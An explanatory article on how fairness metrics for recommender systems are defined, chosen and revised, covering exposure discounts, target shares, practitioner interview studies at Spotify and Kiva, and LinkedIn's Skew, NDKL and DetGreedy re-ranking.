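# Fairness metrics for deployed recommender systems: how they are chosen, adapted and checked, and why they change during testing

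## How the fairness of recommendations is turned into a number

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular user. Streaming services use recommender systems to fill the home page, shops to suggest products, and job sites to match vacancies with people. Systems that personalise search results or advertisements are also recommender systems. Many recommended items are linked to someone who can benefit from the recommendation, such as a seller, a musician or a job applicant. Ranking near the top can bring that person customers or an interview, while nobody may look at items near the bottom. Fairness also matters to users, because the same software may serve some of them worse than others.

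A fairness metric turns a claim about the fairness of recommendations into a number. It consists of a formula with its groups, outcome, cut-off and threshold. Researchers have published dozens of these metrics, and the same list can be fair by one and unfair by another. Much of this disagreement comes from choices people make before they calculate anything, and some comes from where in the system they measure.

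### The stages of a recommender

According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on display advertising on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, an industrial recommender usually has a few hundred milliseconds to choose from a catalogue of billions of items. No model can examine each item closely in that time, so engineers narrow the catalogue in stages, known as a funnel. The first stage, retrieval, uses fast methods to select perhaps a thousand candidates. A heavier model then scores these, usually by predicting whether the user will click, buy or watch. The last stage, re-ranking, rearranges the top of the list by considering the list as a whole, for instance to avoid showing many near-identical videos. Some funnels have more stages. *UniRec* (2026) describes six at the short-video platform Kuaishou, with 8,000, 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6 candidates.

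What the user does next is logged, and the next version of the model trains on that log. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for the Disney+ home page. For each request, the model scores thousands of titles on how likely the viewer is to start them and how long the viewer will stay. The team retrains it frequently during the week on several months of viewing history. Early versions showed nearly every profile the same small set of globally popular titles, regardless of what that profile had watched. A skew like this can reinforce itself through what engineers call a feedback loop. Viewers mostly watch what they see, so the log fills up with the popular titles, and the next model trains on even more evidence that people like them.

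The funnel also limits what re-ranking can repair. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness among the aims that engineers pursue at this stage, along with diversity and revenue, but re-ranking cannot bring back an item that an earlier stage has removed. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender's 30 best items included the item the user later took for only 11.9 to 23.4 per cent of users, depending on the domain. For the other users, no reordering of the 30 could have put the right item first. Similarly, if retrieval drops most of a group of sellers, a metric computed on the final list may show perfect balance among the few that remain.

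Smith and Beattie (2022) argue in *RecSys Fairness Metrics* that fairness needs to be measured within each component of a recommender system. Outsiders can rarely do this, because public datasets have mostly covered only the items users saw. *RecFlow* (2024), a dataset from an industrial system, was made to fill this gap and includes samples of the items rejected at each stage.

### Whose fairness, and of what

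In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) divided people into consumers, who receive recommendations, and providers, whose items are recommended, with the platform as a further party. A person's role depends on the situation. A job seeker is a consumer when a site suggests vacancies to her and a provider when her profile comes up in a recruiter's search for candidates. Every user of a dating site has both roles, since each receives recommendations and is recommended to others.

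Burke's examples show why it matters whether a metric measures fairness to consumers or to providers. A job site may want men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs with similar salaries. If men click more optimistically on well-paid jobs, a system that follows clicks will show them more such jobs than equally qualified women, which is a consumer fairness problem. On Kiva, a site where members fund small loans without interest, the members are in effect donors, and the fairness problem is whether the money reaches providers, here the lending partners, in all regions or only in those that donors favour. A home rental site may have both problems, with minority tenants as consumers and minority landlords as providers. The platform also has its own interests, including its commission and legal obligations, and it decides how much weight each side gets.

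The next choice is whether to measure fairness for groups or for individuals. Group fairness means comparable outcomes for groups, such as women and men. Individual fairness means comparable outcomes for similar individuals, whatever their group, so measuring it requires deciding who is similar to whom. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, observes that many measures of individual fairness skip this step and record only how unequal outcomes are across everybody. Neither kind of fairness implies the other. For example, two groups of musicians may each receive half of all the attention while one star in each group takes nearly all of that half. Rampisela also notes that recommendations can look fair by gender and fair by age, yet be very unfair to people of a particular gender and age.

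The metric then needs an outcome to measure. For providers, this may be a place in the list, the attention it brings, or the clicks, sales and interviews that follow. For consumers, it is usually the quality of the recommendations, such as the share of the top ten that suits the user, but it can also be the salary of the recommended jobs. A cut-off sets how far down the list to measure. According to Rampisela, it is usually between 1 and 20 items because screens are small. Finally, a threshold separates an acceptable gap from an unacceptable one. For example, one method in the experiments of *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) had to give the less exposed group at least 95 per cent of the other group's exposure.

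### Exposure and the position discount

Exposure is the attention an item is expected to receive from the positions in which it appears. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each position *j* a weight *v*(*j*), the fraction of users who examine the item there. Many systems shuffle their results, so an item has a certain probability *P*(*i*, *j*) of landing in each position, and its exposure is the weighted sum:

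Exposure(*i*) = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*), summed over all positions *j*.

The weights *v*(*j*) form the position discount, the assumed rate at which attention falls from the top of the list downwards. The choice of discount can greatly change the score, even when the list stays the same. For example, a list might have four items, with group A in places 1 and 2 and group B in places 3 and 4. If all places count equally, each group has 50 per cent. Under the discount 1/log₂(1 + position), common in the evaluation of search engines, the four places weigh 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Group A then has 1.63 out of a total of 2.56, which is 64 per cent, and group B has 36 per cent. If the weight halves at each place, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the shares become 80 and 20 per cent. With a cut-off after the second place, group A has 100 per cent and group B has none.

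The right discount depends on how people use the list. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, object to the logarithmic discount because it flattens too early. On a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight combined more attention than the first. They add that it has no adjustable parameter, so it applies the same attention pattern to a recruiter who reads dozens of résumés and somebody who wants one web page. They report that on Google Search the first result receives roughly 30 per cent of all clicks and the first page about 90 per cent.

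A platform can measure its own discount. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions eye-tracking and swap experiments, in which the operator swaps the positions of items and compares the clicks. An outside auditor generally has no click data and cannot run such a test, so they have to assume a discount curve.

Sapiezynski and colleagues show with real lists that the assumption about how far down people look can reverse the result. They sent the same query to a dating service 672 times and got 100 profiles each time. White profiles came first in 54 per cent of the lists, although they made up 48 per cent of the profiles on average. Black profiles were overrepresented in the other high places. With a steep discount, which gives the first place a lot of weight, more lists were therefore unfair to Black users than to others. When the researchers assumed that people look at 30 to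 45 per cent of the results on average, fewer lists were unfair to Black users than to others. The racial labels came from error-prone face-analysis software, and the researchers present the result as a demonstration of the method rather than a finding about the dating service. The demonstration is convincing because the lists stayed the same when the assumption changed.

The same study shows how the choice of threshold can change the result. Sapiezynski and colleagues took 412 lists of job candidates from a résumé search engine and checked whether any steepness of the discount would make the exposure of women and men match their shares of the list. About 8 per cent of the lists failed at every steepness when the tolerance was one standard error, but none did when it was two.

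### What share would be fair

A score of 64 per cent can be judged fair or unfair only once someone has decided what it should be. The shares that a metric treats as fair are called its target distribution. The main options are equal shares, shares that match the candidate pool, and shares in proportion to relevance, meaning how well the items suit the user.

Suppose the four items were chosen from ten candidates, seven from group A and three from group B. Suppose also that the two items from A have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 of suiting the user, and the two from B have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, so the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. A's target share of exposure is 50 per cent if the groups get equal shares, 70 per cent if shares match the candidate pool, and 60 per cent if shares are proportional to average relevance. The table shows how many percentage points A's exposure is above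 or below each target.

| Position discount | A's share of exposure | Equal shares (target 50%) | Candidate pool (target 70%) | Relevance (target 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (counting places) | 50% | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| 1/log₂(1 + position) | 64% | +14 | −6 | +4 |
| Halving at each place | 80% | +30 | +10 | +20 |

One list thus favours A, favours B or is exactly fair, depending on the row and the column.

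Equal shares need no data about merit, but they ignore how many candidates each group has. Pool shares correct for that, and Singh and Joachims get a similar effect by comparing each group's average exposure per item instead of its total. But the pool itself can be biased by how it was assembled. Sapiezynski and colleagues imagine a job site that refuses to add women to its database of software engineers. Every list drawn from that database could match the pool perfectly even though the site excludes women. Outside statistics sometimes avoid this problem. Women outnumber men among nurses in the United States by about 9.5 to 1, so a fair list of nurses might have a similar ratio. But recruiters' queries tend to be more specific, and nobody publishes the sex ratio of, for example, Android developers with three years' experience in Greenville, Alabama.

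Setting exposure in proportion to relevance addresses a different problem, that a ranking can turn a trivial difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for an engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77 per cent of employers would find the applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. Under the logarithmic discount, the men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. The paper describes this as 30 per cent less exposure for the women, which fits the difference of 0.32 between the two averages, but dividing that difference by the men's average gives 45 per cent less. A target in proportion to relevance would allow the men only slightly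 more exposure than the women.

A single list may be unable to meet such a target, because only one applicant can be ranked first. The usual solution is to average over many lists. If the system shows half the users the four-item list in its original order and the other half the same list with the groups' positions swapped, each group gets 50 per cent under any discount. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) calls this approach amortised fairness.

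Platforms cannot observe relevance directly, so they estimate it from clicks, ratings and other behaviour. These estimates can reflect past rankings, because people cannot click on items they have not seen. For example, two items may suit users equally well, so that half of those who look at either one click on it. If the first has always been in place 1 and the second in place 4, and attention follows the logarithmic discount, then out of 1,000 users, all 1,000 look at the first item and 431 look at the second, which gives 500 clicks and 215. A system that treats clicks as relevance will rate the items at 70 to 30, the same ratio as their exposure. A metric that requires exposure in proportion to relevance therefore gives the old ranking a perfect score, even though the first item got more clicks only because it was ranked higher.

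In this simple case, dividing each item's clicks by the number of people who looked at it corrects the bias, and both items come out at one half. Singh and Joachims refer to techniques that do this on real data. These techniques are only as good as the estimate of who looked, though, and Khokher and colleagues abandoned a related reweighting of training data at Disney+ after it made the training unstable. The correction also doesn't help when the users themselves are biased. Singh and Joachims note that the men's lead of 0.03 might come from 3 per cent of employers being prejudiced against women, a problem they leave aside. Estimates can also be less certain for one group than for another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* gives an example in which both groups should contain the same number of relevant candidates, but a ranking method designed for fairness still picks far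 fewer relevant candidates from group B.

The pool needs no clicks, which is a reason to prefer it as a target. But at the ranking stage it contains only the items that retrieval let through, and retrieval models also learn from user behaviour. A team therefore has to check where the figures came from, whichever target it picks.

### Does a gain for providers cost consumers?

Giving a group more exposure often makes the list less valuable to the user. In the four-item example, swapping the second item (relevance 0.55) and the third (relevance 0.45) changes the order from A, A, B, B to A, B, A, B. Under the logarithmic discount, this raises group B's share of exposure from 36 to 41 per cent. If the value of a list to the user is the sum of each item's relevance times the attention it gets, the loss is the difference in relevance (0.10) times the difference in attention between the two places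 (0.13), or about 1 per cent of the list's value. If the items from B had a relevance of only 0.05 each, the same swap would lower the value by about 6 per cent. If the two swapped items were equally relevant, the value would not change.

Singh and Joachims find the same pattern with their applicants. Requiring equal average exposure for women and men lowers the ranking's measured usefulness to the employer from 3.8193 to 3.8031, less than half of one per cent. When they reduce the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03, the constraint still produces the same ranking because it does not depend on relevance, and usefulness falls by roughly a fifth. Rampisela gives the example of a film service that recommends niche films to a general audience, which increases the films' exposure but gives viewers a worse experience.

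The calculations so far assume that the relevance figures are correct. If the system has underrated the items from B, moving them up may give users better recommendations, even though calculations with the old figures will still show a loss. The Disney+ experiments seem to be an example, though a weaker one than it may seem. Khokher and colleagues added a component that separates the effect of popularity from the viewer's own interests. On recorded data, it cut the overlap between a viewer's recommendations and the platform's 50 most popular titles from about 10 to about 5 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy in the top ten from about 0.035 to 0.028 on their measure. In the live test, however, a version with this component raised engagement the most of the four versions tested, by 0.48 per cent over the old system, compared with 0.43 and 0.41 per cent for the two versions without it.

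The fourth version also had the component, and it came last with 0.35. The winning version raised the diversity of titles the least. A cautious reading is that the loss of accuracy on recorded data did not visibly hurt viewers. It is harder to say whether the makers of less popular titles gained much, and popularity is only a rough proxy for how providers are treated.

Other writers also warn against assuming that the conflict always occurs. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with engineers at large technology companies, cites research in which optimising for several aims at once did not necessarily hurt particular groups of users. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) adds that what helps one side can also help another, since listeners who find more niche music may use the service more, and good recommendations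 build trust that providers also depend on.

### Metric drift

There are so many choices that a team seldom gets them all right before it starts testing. The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed usually began with metrics from earlier projects and, in a typical project, wrote more than five new ones. A change in the definition of a fairness metric during testing can be called metric drift, a descriptive term with no settled definition in the literature. The team may change the formula, groups, outcome, target, cut-off or threshold.

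It also fits poorly with the usual meaning of "drift" in machine learning, which is a change in the world or the data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, uses the word for changes in a model's inputs, in its predictions, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Work on fairness has mostly followed this usage. *FairCanary* (2021) tracks unfairness over time through shifts in a model's predictions, and *Is It Still Fair?* studies what happens to fairness algorithms and metrics when patterns in the data change. In all of these, the definition of the metric stays fixed while its measured value changes.

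When a metric's target depends on data, the target can change without metric drift. Suppose a metric compares women's exposure with their share of the applicants. If that share rises, the target rises too, but this is not metric drift because the rule for calculating the target is the same. If the team decides to exclude applicants with incomplete profiles from the pool, that is metric drift because it changes the rule.

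The system and the formula can both change in the same week. Suppose a team uses the halving discount on the original list and reports that group B has 20 per cent of the exposure. A week later, the retrained system produces the order A, B, A, B, the team has switched to the logarithmic discount, and it reports 41 per cent. Under the old discount, the new order gives B 33 per cent, so the system accounts for 13 of the 21 points and the formula for 8. But under the new discount, the old order gives B 36 per cent, so the system accounts for only 5 points and the formula for 16. Neither split is more correct, and calculating either one requires the old definition and the old lists.

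## How practitioners and providers choose a metric

Jessie Smith, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, led several interview studies on how people choose fairness metrics, one of them during an internship at the music streaming service Spotify. Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), brings these studies together. The participants include engineers, the staff of a lending nonprofit, and providers, whom designers of metrics rarely consult.

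### A decision tree for ranking

By 2022 practitioners had plenty of metrics and ethical principles, but little help in choosing between them. Smith and Beattie cite a count of more than 80 documents that set out principles or guidelines for AI. They warn that a team under time pressure may "just choose one" metric to get an audit started, and that teams in the same company may end up with competing metrics. In a 2022 conference talk from Spotify, *Challenges in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating Fairness and Bias*, Beattie and colleagues noted that practitioners are often not fairness experts and can easily pick a metric poorly suited to their application.

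For yes/no classification, teams could already use Aequitas, a toolkit for checking classifiers, which has a decision tree that leads to a metric through a series of questions. One question is whether the intervention is punitive or assistive, because that can affect which kind of mistake is worse. When a tax office selects people to investigate, the worse mistake may be selecting someone honest, whereas for a charity selecting people to help, it may be missing someone in need. Once a team knows which mistake matters more, it can compare how often that mistake happens to each group.

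Counting mistakes, as one would for a classifier, doesn't carry over to ranking. A team must know the right answer for each case, and for recommendations it rarely does. The usual substitute is clicks, which partly reflect past rankings. A ranking also has no clear line between yes and no, since place 11 just gets less attention than place 10. Finally, places are limited. If ten songs suit a listener, a classifier could label all ten as suitable, but a list with room for five must leave out at least five of them, however good the model is.

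*Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023) presents a decision tree for choosing a recommender's fairness metrics. Smith and colleagues collected 42 papers and kept the 24 that introduced a new metric and made assumptions a large commercial system could meet. The second condition ruled out metrics that require knowing the correct ranking. Of the 24 papers, 14 had metrics for providers, 9 had metrics for consumers, and 1 had both.

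A practitioner starts by describing a possible harm in ordinary words, then decides whether it affects providers or consumers and whether to compare groups or individuals. For groups of providers, they next choose between checking one group against a target and comparing several groups with each other. They then decide whether the main worry is that a group hardly appears in the recommendations or that it appears too low in the lists. Finally, they decide what would count as fair, such as a certain share of the top places or exposure in proportion to relevance.

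The branches end in 14 categories, nine for providers and five for consumers. Practitioners may still have to choose a metric within a category. The category for several provider groups' shares of the top places contains five metrics, which differ in ways such as whether and how they discount lower positions.

### Where practitioners got stuck

The researchers tested the tree in 15 interviews with people who worked on recommendations at Spotify, and revised it five times during the process. Each participant picked a system they knew and a harm it might cause.

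Some participants already got stuck when choosing between fairness to providers and fairness to consumers. One worried that recommendations might reinforce stereotypes about countries. This seemed to harm the listeners who receive them, but it could equally harm the artists from those countries. Another participant wanted to know whether the system treated little-known artists unfairly, and could compare their exposure with either a target or another group's exposure. The two comparisons seemed equally appropriate.

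Four participants found it hardest to choose between the whole distribution of recommendations and the top of the list. Three of them said they lacked the technical knowledge, and two thought the problem fit both branches. The choice matters because a group can have its full share of all recommendations and still be at the bottom of every list.

Four participants said that choosing between group and individual fairness was one of their easiest decisions, but the researchers judged that all four chose the option that fitted their problem less well. One wanted to compare artists from different countries, which is a question about groups, but chose individual fairness. This may be the study's most useful finding, because people are unlikely to ask for help with a decision that feels easy.

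When participants didn't know enough to decide what would count as fair, some made the easiest choice. One chose a "utility" metric because the company already used that word for its business goals, so a product manager would be easier to persuade. Smith considers this a valid reason, since a metric nobody understands is unlikely to change any decision, but adds that the team should know what it gives up.

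It was also unclear who should decide. Participants generally wanted product managers to set the aims and engineers to work out the details. One had previously worked at a company where whichever engineer implemented the metric ended up making the fairness decisions.

Smith concludes that there is often no single correct path through the tree, so guidance should explain the consequences of each choice instead of prescribing one. Teams could also name the specific harm, since several participants found the word "fairness" confusing. For difficult choices, Smith proposes workshops in which affected people, domain experts, engineers and fairness evaluators compare the options and justify their choice. These suggestions seem sensible, but the interviews can't show that they lead to better metrics, because all the interviews took place at one company and nobody compared choices made with and without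 the tree.

### Metrics designed by providers

Practitioners mostly have to guess what providers would find unfair. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked providers to design the metrics themselves. They held four 90-minute online focus groups with six content creators, who post on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven dating app users. The researchers did not define fairness. Participants recalled experiences that had felt unfair, agreed on a platform, and wrote goals and a one-sentence definition of fairness. Each then designed at least one metric, specifying the data it needs, the groups to compare and the threshold for calling the platform fair.

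Of the two kinds of provider, creators mostly wanted more exposure, while dating app users often wanted less, or at least less to the wrong people. One participant who was looking for women kept getting likes from men. Another received a racist message from someone outside their stated preferences. A metric that simply rewards exposure would count these contacts as a benefit.

The table lists some of the proposals and a likely consequence of adopting each. The last two consequences relate to concerns raised in the focus groups or the paper, and the others follow from how the metrics work.

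| Proposed by | Metric | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Average exposure of different demographic groups, which should be within 5% of each other | The platform needs data on creators' race, gender and so on |
| Creator | Share of a user's feed that comes from accounts with few followers | The platform can raise the share by filling the lowest places with small accounts |
| Dating app user | Share of the intended audience that sees a profile, which should be at least 50–60% | Users have to look through a huge number of profiles |
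| Dating app user | Number of clearly incompatible profiles that a user sees | The app follows stated preferences, including discriminatory ones |
| Dating app user | Diversity of the profiles a user sees, which should be at least 50% | Some users meet more people who are hostile to them |

Several thresholds would need more work before a platform could use them. Suppose posts by one group of creators reach 4 per cent of their followers on average, and posts by another group reach 8 per cent. The gap is 4 percentage points, so it passes if "within 5%" means percentage points, even though one group gets twice the exposure. The target of reaching 50 per cent of the intended audience may be impossible to meet. In a city with 10,000 men and 10,000 women on the app, all looking for the other sex, each woman would have to see 5,000 men's profiles on average, which would take 100 days at 50 profiles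 a day.

Some proposals conflict. One artist wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, because people she knew had found their work in it and were losing views. Another participant made AI-generated art and would have found a ban unfair. Some of the dating app users wanted the app to show more diverse profiles to reduce discrimination, but this could expose trans users to people who hate them. To resolve these conflicts, someone has to decide whose complaint matters more, and no formula can do that.

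Participants also saw how a platform could satisfy a metric without becoming fairer. One feared that developers would stop caring once the number was good enough. Another pointed out that a platform could reach its target by driving away the people it was supposed to treat fairly. For example, suppose everyone outside a minority gets 100 views. Five members of the minority also get 100 each, but another five get 20, so the minority's average is 60. If the five with 20 views leave, that average rises to 100 and the gap disappears.

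The study had only 13 participants, mostly white women, so it can't show what providers in general want, and nobody calculated the proposed metrics on real data. Smith also notes that creators often felt unfairly treated when they didn't get the views they wanted, and calls these "selfish conceptions of fairness". Since providers compete for the same places, no ranking can satisfy all of them. Focus groups therefore seem better suited to finding harms that a metric should cover, such as exposure to the wrong audience, than to setting the metric's target.

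### Different ideas of fairness at Kiva

People can disagree about fairness even when they work for the same organisation and share its mission. In *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues studied this at Kiva, the lending platform Burke used as an example. They interviewed 23 employees in nine teams and identified four ways of reasoning about fairness, which they call logics.

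Employees with a consequence-based logic judge fairness by results. For some, the best result is the greatest benefit to borrowers, which Kiva estimates with an "impact scorecard" that includes the type of loan and the poverty of the country. For others, it is the lowest risk for lenders. In the contract-based logic, fairness is equal opportunity, so people with little access to money should come first. The character-based logic leaves it to lenders to judge who deserves a loan, often with the help of a photo. The duty-based logic is about Kiva's own responsibilities. One employee rejected the idea that Kiva is just a marketplace with no control over which loans get funded, pointing out that its staff had made the algorithm that presents the loans.

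These logics lead to different rankings. High-impact loans are often risky because the borrowers are poor. If Kiva ranks these loans first, lenders may lose money and leave, but if it ranks safe loans first, it may neglect the people it was founded to help. Lenders' preferences can also conflict with equal opportunity. For example, an employee had heard lenders say they wouldn't fund a beauty salon because it didn't feel important.

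One employee disagreed that risk and impact are opposites, since a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. Suppose that lenders always relend what they get back, and that each loan is either repaid in full or lost. If 98 per cent of loans are repaid, $25 funds 50 loans on average before it is lost. At 80 per cent, it funds only five, so each risky loan would have to do ten times as much good as a safe one to achieve the same total. But this calculation counts only the total benefit, and borrowers with risky loans might still get nothing.

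Even the goal of equal opportunity can favour different groups, depending on where opportunity is measured. Women around the world have less access to finance, and historically 80 per cent of Kiva's loans have gone to women. But women are much more likely than men to get funding on Kiva. Kiva would need to promote women's loans more if its metric used the worldwide gap as the reference, or men's loans more if the metric used borrowers' chances on the platform.

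Smith suggests that Kiva can use several logics at once. Its website shows loans in themed rows, so one row could follow the lender's past choices, another could contain loans likely to go unfunded, and a third could contain loans with high impact scores. Each row could have its own metric, but Kiva would still have to decide which row comes first. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) approaches the problem through social choice, the theory of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

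### Settling for a satisfactory metric

Teams rarely have the time or authority to work through all these questions. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness and recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. They found that competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for buy-in lead teams to "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a satisfactory option instead of looking for the best one. They call this process pragmatic fairness.

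Fairness evaluators and model builders have competing interests partly because they often work in different teams, and the builders want to release the model quickly. One expert said a modelling team might express interest but have no time that quarter, and ask the evaluators to come back in three to six months.

Evaluators may also be unable to choose the definition of fairness, because a product manager or someone higher up has already chosen it. Evaluators often lack demographic data too, so some measure how unequal exposure is across all providers, which doesn't require it. But this can't show which groups get the least exposure. If all the women and men on a platform swapped places, the score would stay the same. Access to users is also difficult, so one team used test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, to get an idea of what people there might see.

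Buy-in means management's support, which is easier to get for a simple metric that doesn't threaten revenue. Practitioners had already reported in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) that fairness work got resources only when it matched business priorities.

These constraints can affect the threshold as well as the formula. Several experts said that they make the system as fair as possible without letting performance fall by more than a set amount. Suppose a team can reduce the gap between two groups from 12 to 6 points by losing 0.4 per cent of engagement, or to 2 points by losing 1 per cent. If the company accepts a loss of at most 0.5 per cent, the gap will be 6 points. If it instead keeps engagement as high as possible while requiring a gap of at most 3 points, the gap will be 2. Under the first rule, the company's limit on lost engagement determines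 how much unfairness remains.

The main argument for settling for an imperfect metric is that no perfect one exists. Every recommender will be unfair by some definition, and a team that measures nothing may never notice a problem it could have fixed. One expert added that a simple metric can be a starting point for a better one. Smith also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can make the world more just without first agreeing on what perfect justice would be. In Smith's summary, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues on philosophical grounds that many metrics assume a perfectly just world and may therefore be useless or even harmful in the real one. This is a good reason to judge a metric by its effects, but it doesn't show that a company has set the right limit on lost engagement.

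The argument against settling is that the compromises tend to favour the company. Some teams look for problems in complaints on social media, so somebody has to be harmed before they measure anything. Others compare groups that matter to the business, such as large and small music producers, instead of groups defined by race or gender. Smith points out that the two kinds of group may overlap. For instance, a measure of song "quality" may put artists with less money at a disadvantage because their recording equipment is worse. Smith also accepts that too much pragmatism could reinforce existing power structures. Once a metric looks good, management may see no reason to pay for a better one.

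The 21 interviews don't show whether teams return to a metric after settling for it, because nobody followed a metric over time. The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed did rewrite their metrics during testing, although a new metric isn't necessarily better. A team that writes down what its first metric leaves out makes it easier for others to ask for one that covers more.

### From a vague aim to two metrics

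In *Finding fairness with a fickle framing* (Information Matters, 2022), a researcher who worked on this problem at Spotify remarks that people often understand fairness "in spirit" but are less sure how to implement it. One example is the aim of giving new artists a fair chance. Suppose a streaming service recommends ten songs to each listener every week, and new artists made 20 per cent of the songs it can choose from.

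The team first has to define "new artist". It might choose artists who released their first song in the past year, which includes newcomers with large marketing budgets and excludes artists who have gone a decade without finding an audience. The team is concerned that too few listeners hear new artists, so it needs a provider metric, though it may also check that listeners don't skip more songs. Because it wants to help new artists in general, it chooses group fairness.

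The team now has two options that seem equally reasonable. It can compare new artists with a fixed target and look at all recommended places. Or it can compare them with established artists, look at how high their songs appear, and aim for exposure in proportion to relevance. Under the second option, if a new artist's song has on average a 50 per cent chance of suiting a listener and an established artist's song has a 60 per cent chance, new artists account for 17 per cent of the total relevance of the available songs and should get at least 17 per cent of the exposure.

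The team tests two versions of the system. Version A puts songs by new artists in places 9 and 10 of every list, while version B puts one in place 1. The exposure figures in the table use the logarithmic position discount.

| | Share of places | Exposure in proportion to relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A fixed target | Established artists |
| Minimum for new artists | 20% of places | 17% of exposure |
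| Version A (places 9 and 10) | 20%, fair | 13%, unfair |
| Version B (place 1) | 10%, unfair | 22%, fair |

To choose between the metrics, the team could find out how people listen. If most stop after a few songs, few hear the songs in places 9 and 10, so the share of places is misleading. If they usually play the whole list or shuffle it, the logarithmic discount is wrong and version A gives new artists more listeners.

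One of the 21 experts suggested also asking how a metric could improve without any progress towards the goal. The share of places would be just as high if one new artist took all of them. The other metric's weakness is its estimate of relevance, which may be too low for new artists because few people have heard their songs. If the model lowered its estimate for them from 50 to 30 per cent, their minimum share of exposure would fall from 17 to 11 per cent, and version A would count as fair without any change to its ranking.

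## LinkedIn's candidate search: from shares of a list to outcomes

Interviews show how teams choose a fairness metric, but seldom what happens to it afterwards. The professional networking site LinkedIn has an unusually long public record of its work on fairness metrics. Between 2019 and 2023, its staff published their formulas, described a live test and explained why they adopted another definition of fairness. Outside researchers later checked its candidate search.

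Recruiters use the search in LinkedIn Recruiter to find candidates, who are the providers in this system, and send them messages called InMails. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased* (2021), LinkedIn had discovered years earlier that its matching algorithms referred more men than women for open roles. The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, and men often pursue new jobs more aggressively than women. LinkedIn built a second program to correct the algorithms' results.

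### Skew, MinSkew and NDKL

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, compare each group's share of the top *k* places with a target share:

Skew@*k* = ln(group's share of the top *k* ÷ group's target share)

Suppose the target for women is 40 per cent and the top ten contains three women. Women's Skew@10 is ln(0.3/0.4), about −0.29, and men's is ln(0.7/0.6), about 0.15. A group with exactly its target share scores zero. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so half the target share gives −0.69 and double gives 0.69. (The paper's own example gives −0.3 for half the target share, which is the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one in its formula.)

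MinSkew@*k* is the lowest Skew of any group, here −0.29. It can't be above zero, because one group can exceed its share only if another falls short. A company can average MinSkew over millions of searches, but the average doesn't show which group fell short, because it may be women in some searches and men in others.

Skew also ignores the order within the top *k*. A third measure, NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence), covers every cut-off from the first place to the last. For each cut-off *i*, it first measures how far the groups' shares are from their targets:

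*d*(*i*) = Σ share of the top *i* × ln(share of the top *i* ÷ target share), summed over the groups.

This is the average of the groups' Skews, weighted by their shares of the list. For the top ten in the example, it is 0.02. NDKL is the average of *d*(*i*) over all cut-offs, weighted by the logarithmic discount.

NDKL is 0.43 if the three women are in places 8, 9 and 10, and 0.13 if they are in places 2, 5 and 8, although Skew@10 is −0.29 in both cases. About nine tenths of the 0.13 comes from the first place, which can't match a 40/60 target because it holds only one person. NDKL is therefore useful for comparing lists, but a value above zero doesn't mean that a better ranking was possible. Geyik and colleagues add that it is harder to interpret than Skew and doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage.

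### Re-ranking and the 2018 test

LinkedIn chose the gender mix of the candidates who match the recruiter's search as its target. Geyik and colleagues describe this as roughly equal opportunity, assuming that everyone who matches the search is qualified. That assumption is generous, since it treats someone who barely matches the same as an ideal candidate. But the target is easy to explain, and recruiters who know the gender mix of a talent pool see the same mix in their results.

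The re-ranking program, DetGreedy, works on the scores of the existing model. It fills the list one place at a time:

1. For place *k*, it multiplies *k* by each group's target share. Rounding down gives the group's minimum number of places so far, and rounding up gives its maximum.
2. If a group is below its minimum, the group's best remaining candidate gets the place. If several groups are, the highest score among them decides.
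3. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

With a target of 40 per cent, women must have at least one of the first three places (3 × 0.4 = 1.2, rounded down) and two of the first five. If every man has a higher score than every woman, the women get places 3, 5, 8 and 10. The top ten then matches the target exactly, but each woman ranks as low as the rule allows.

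DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups but can fail with four or more, which would matter if LinkedIn wanted to balance combinations of gender and age. In simulations, three alternative algorithms met the minimums more reliably with many groups, but DetGreedy kept more of the high-scoring candidates near the top. LinkedIn chose it partly for that reason and partly because it was simple to build.

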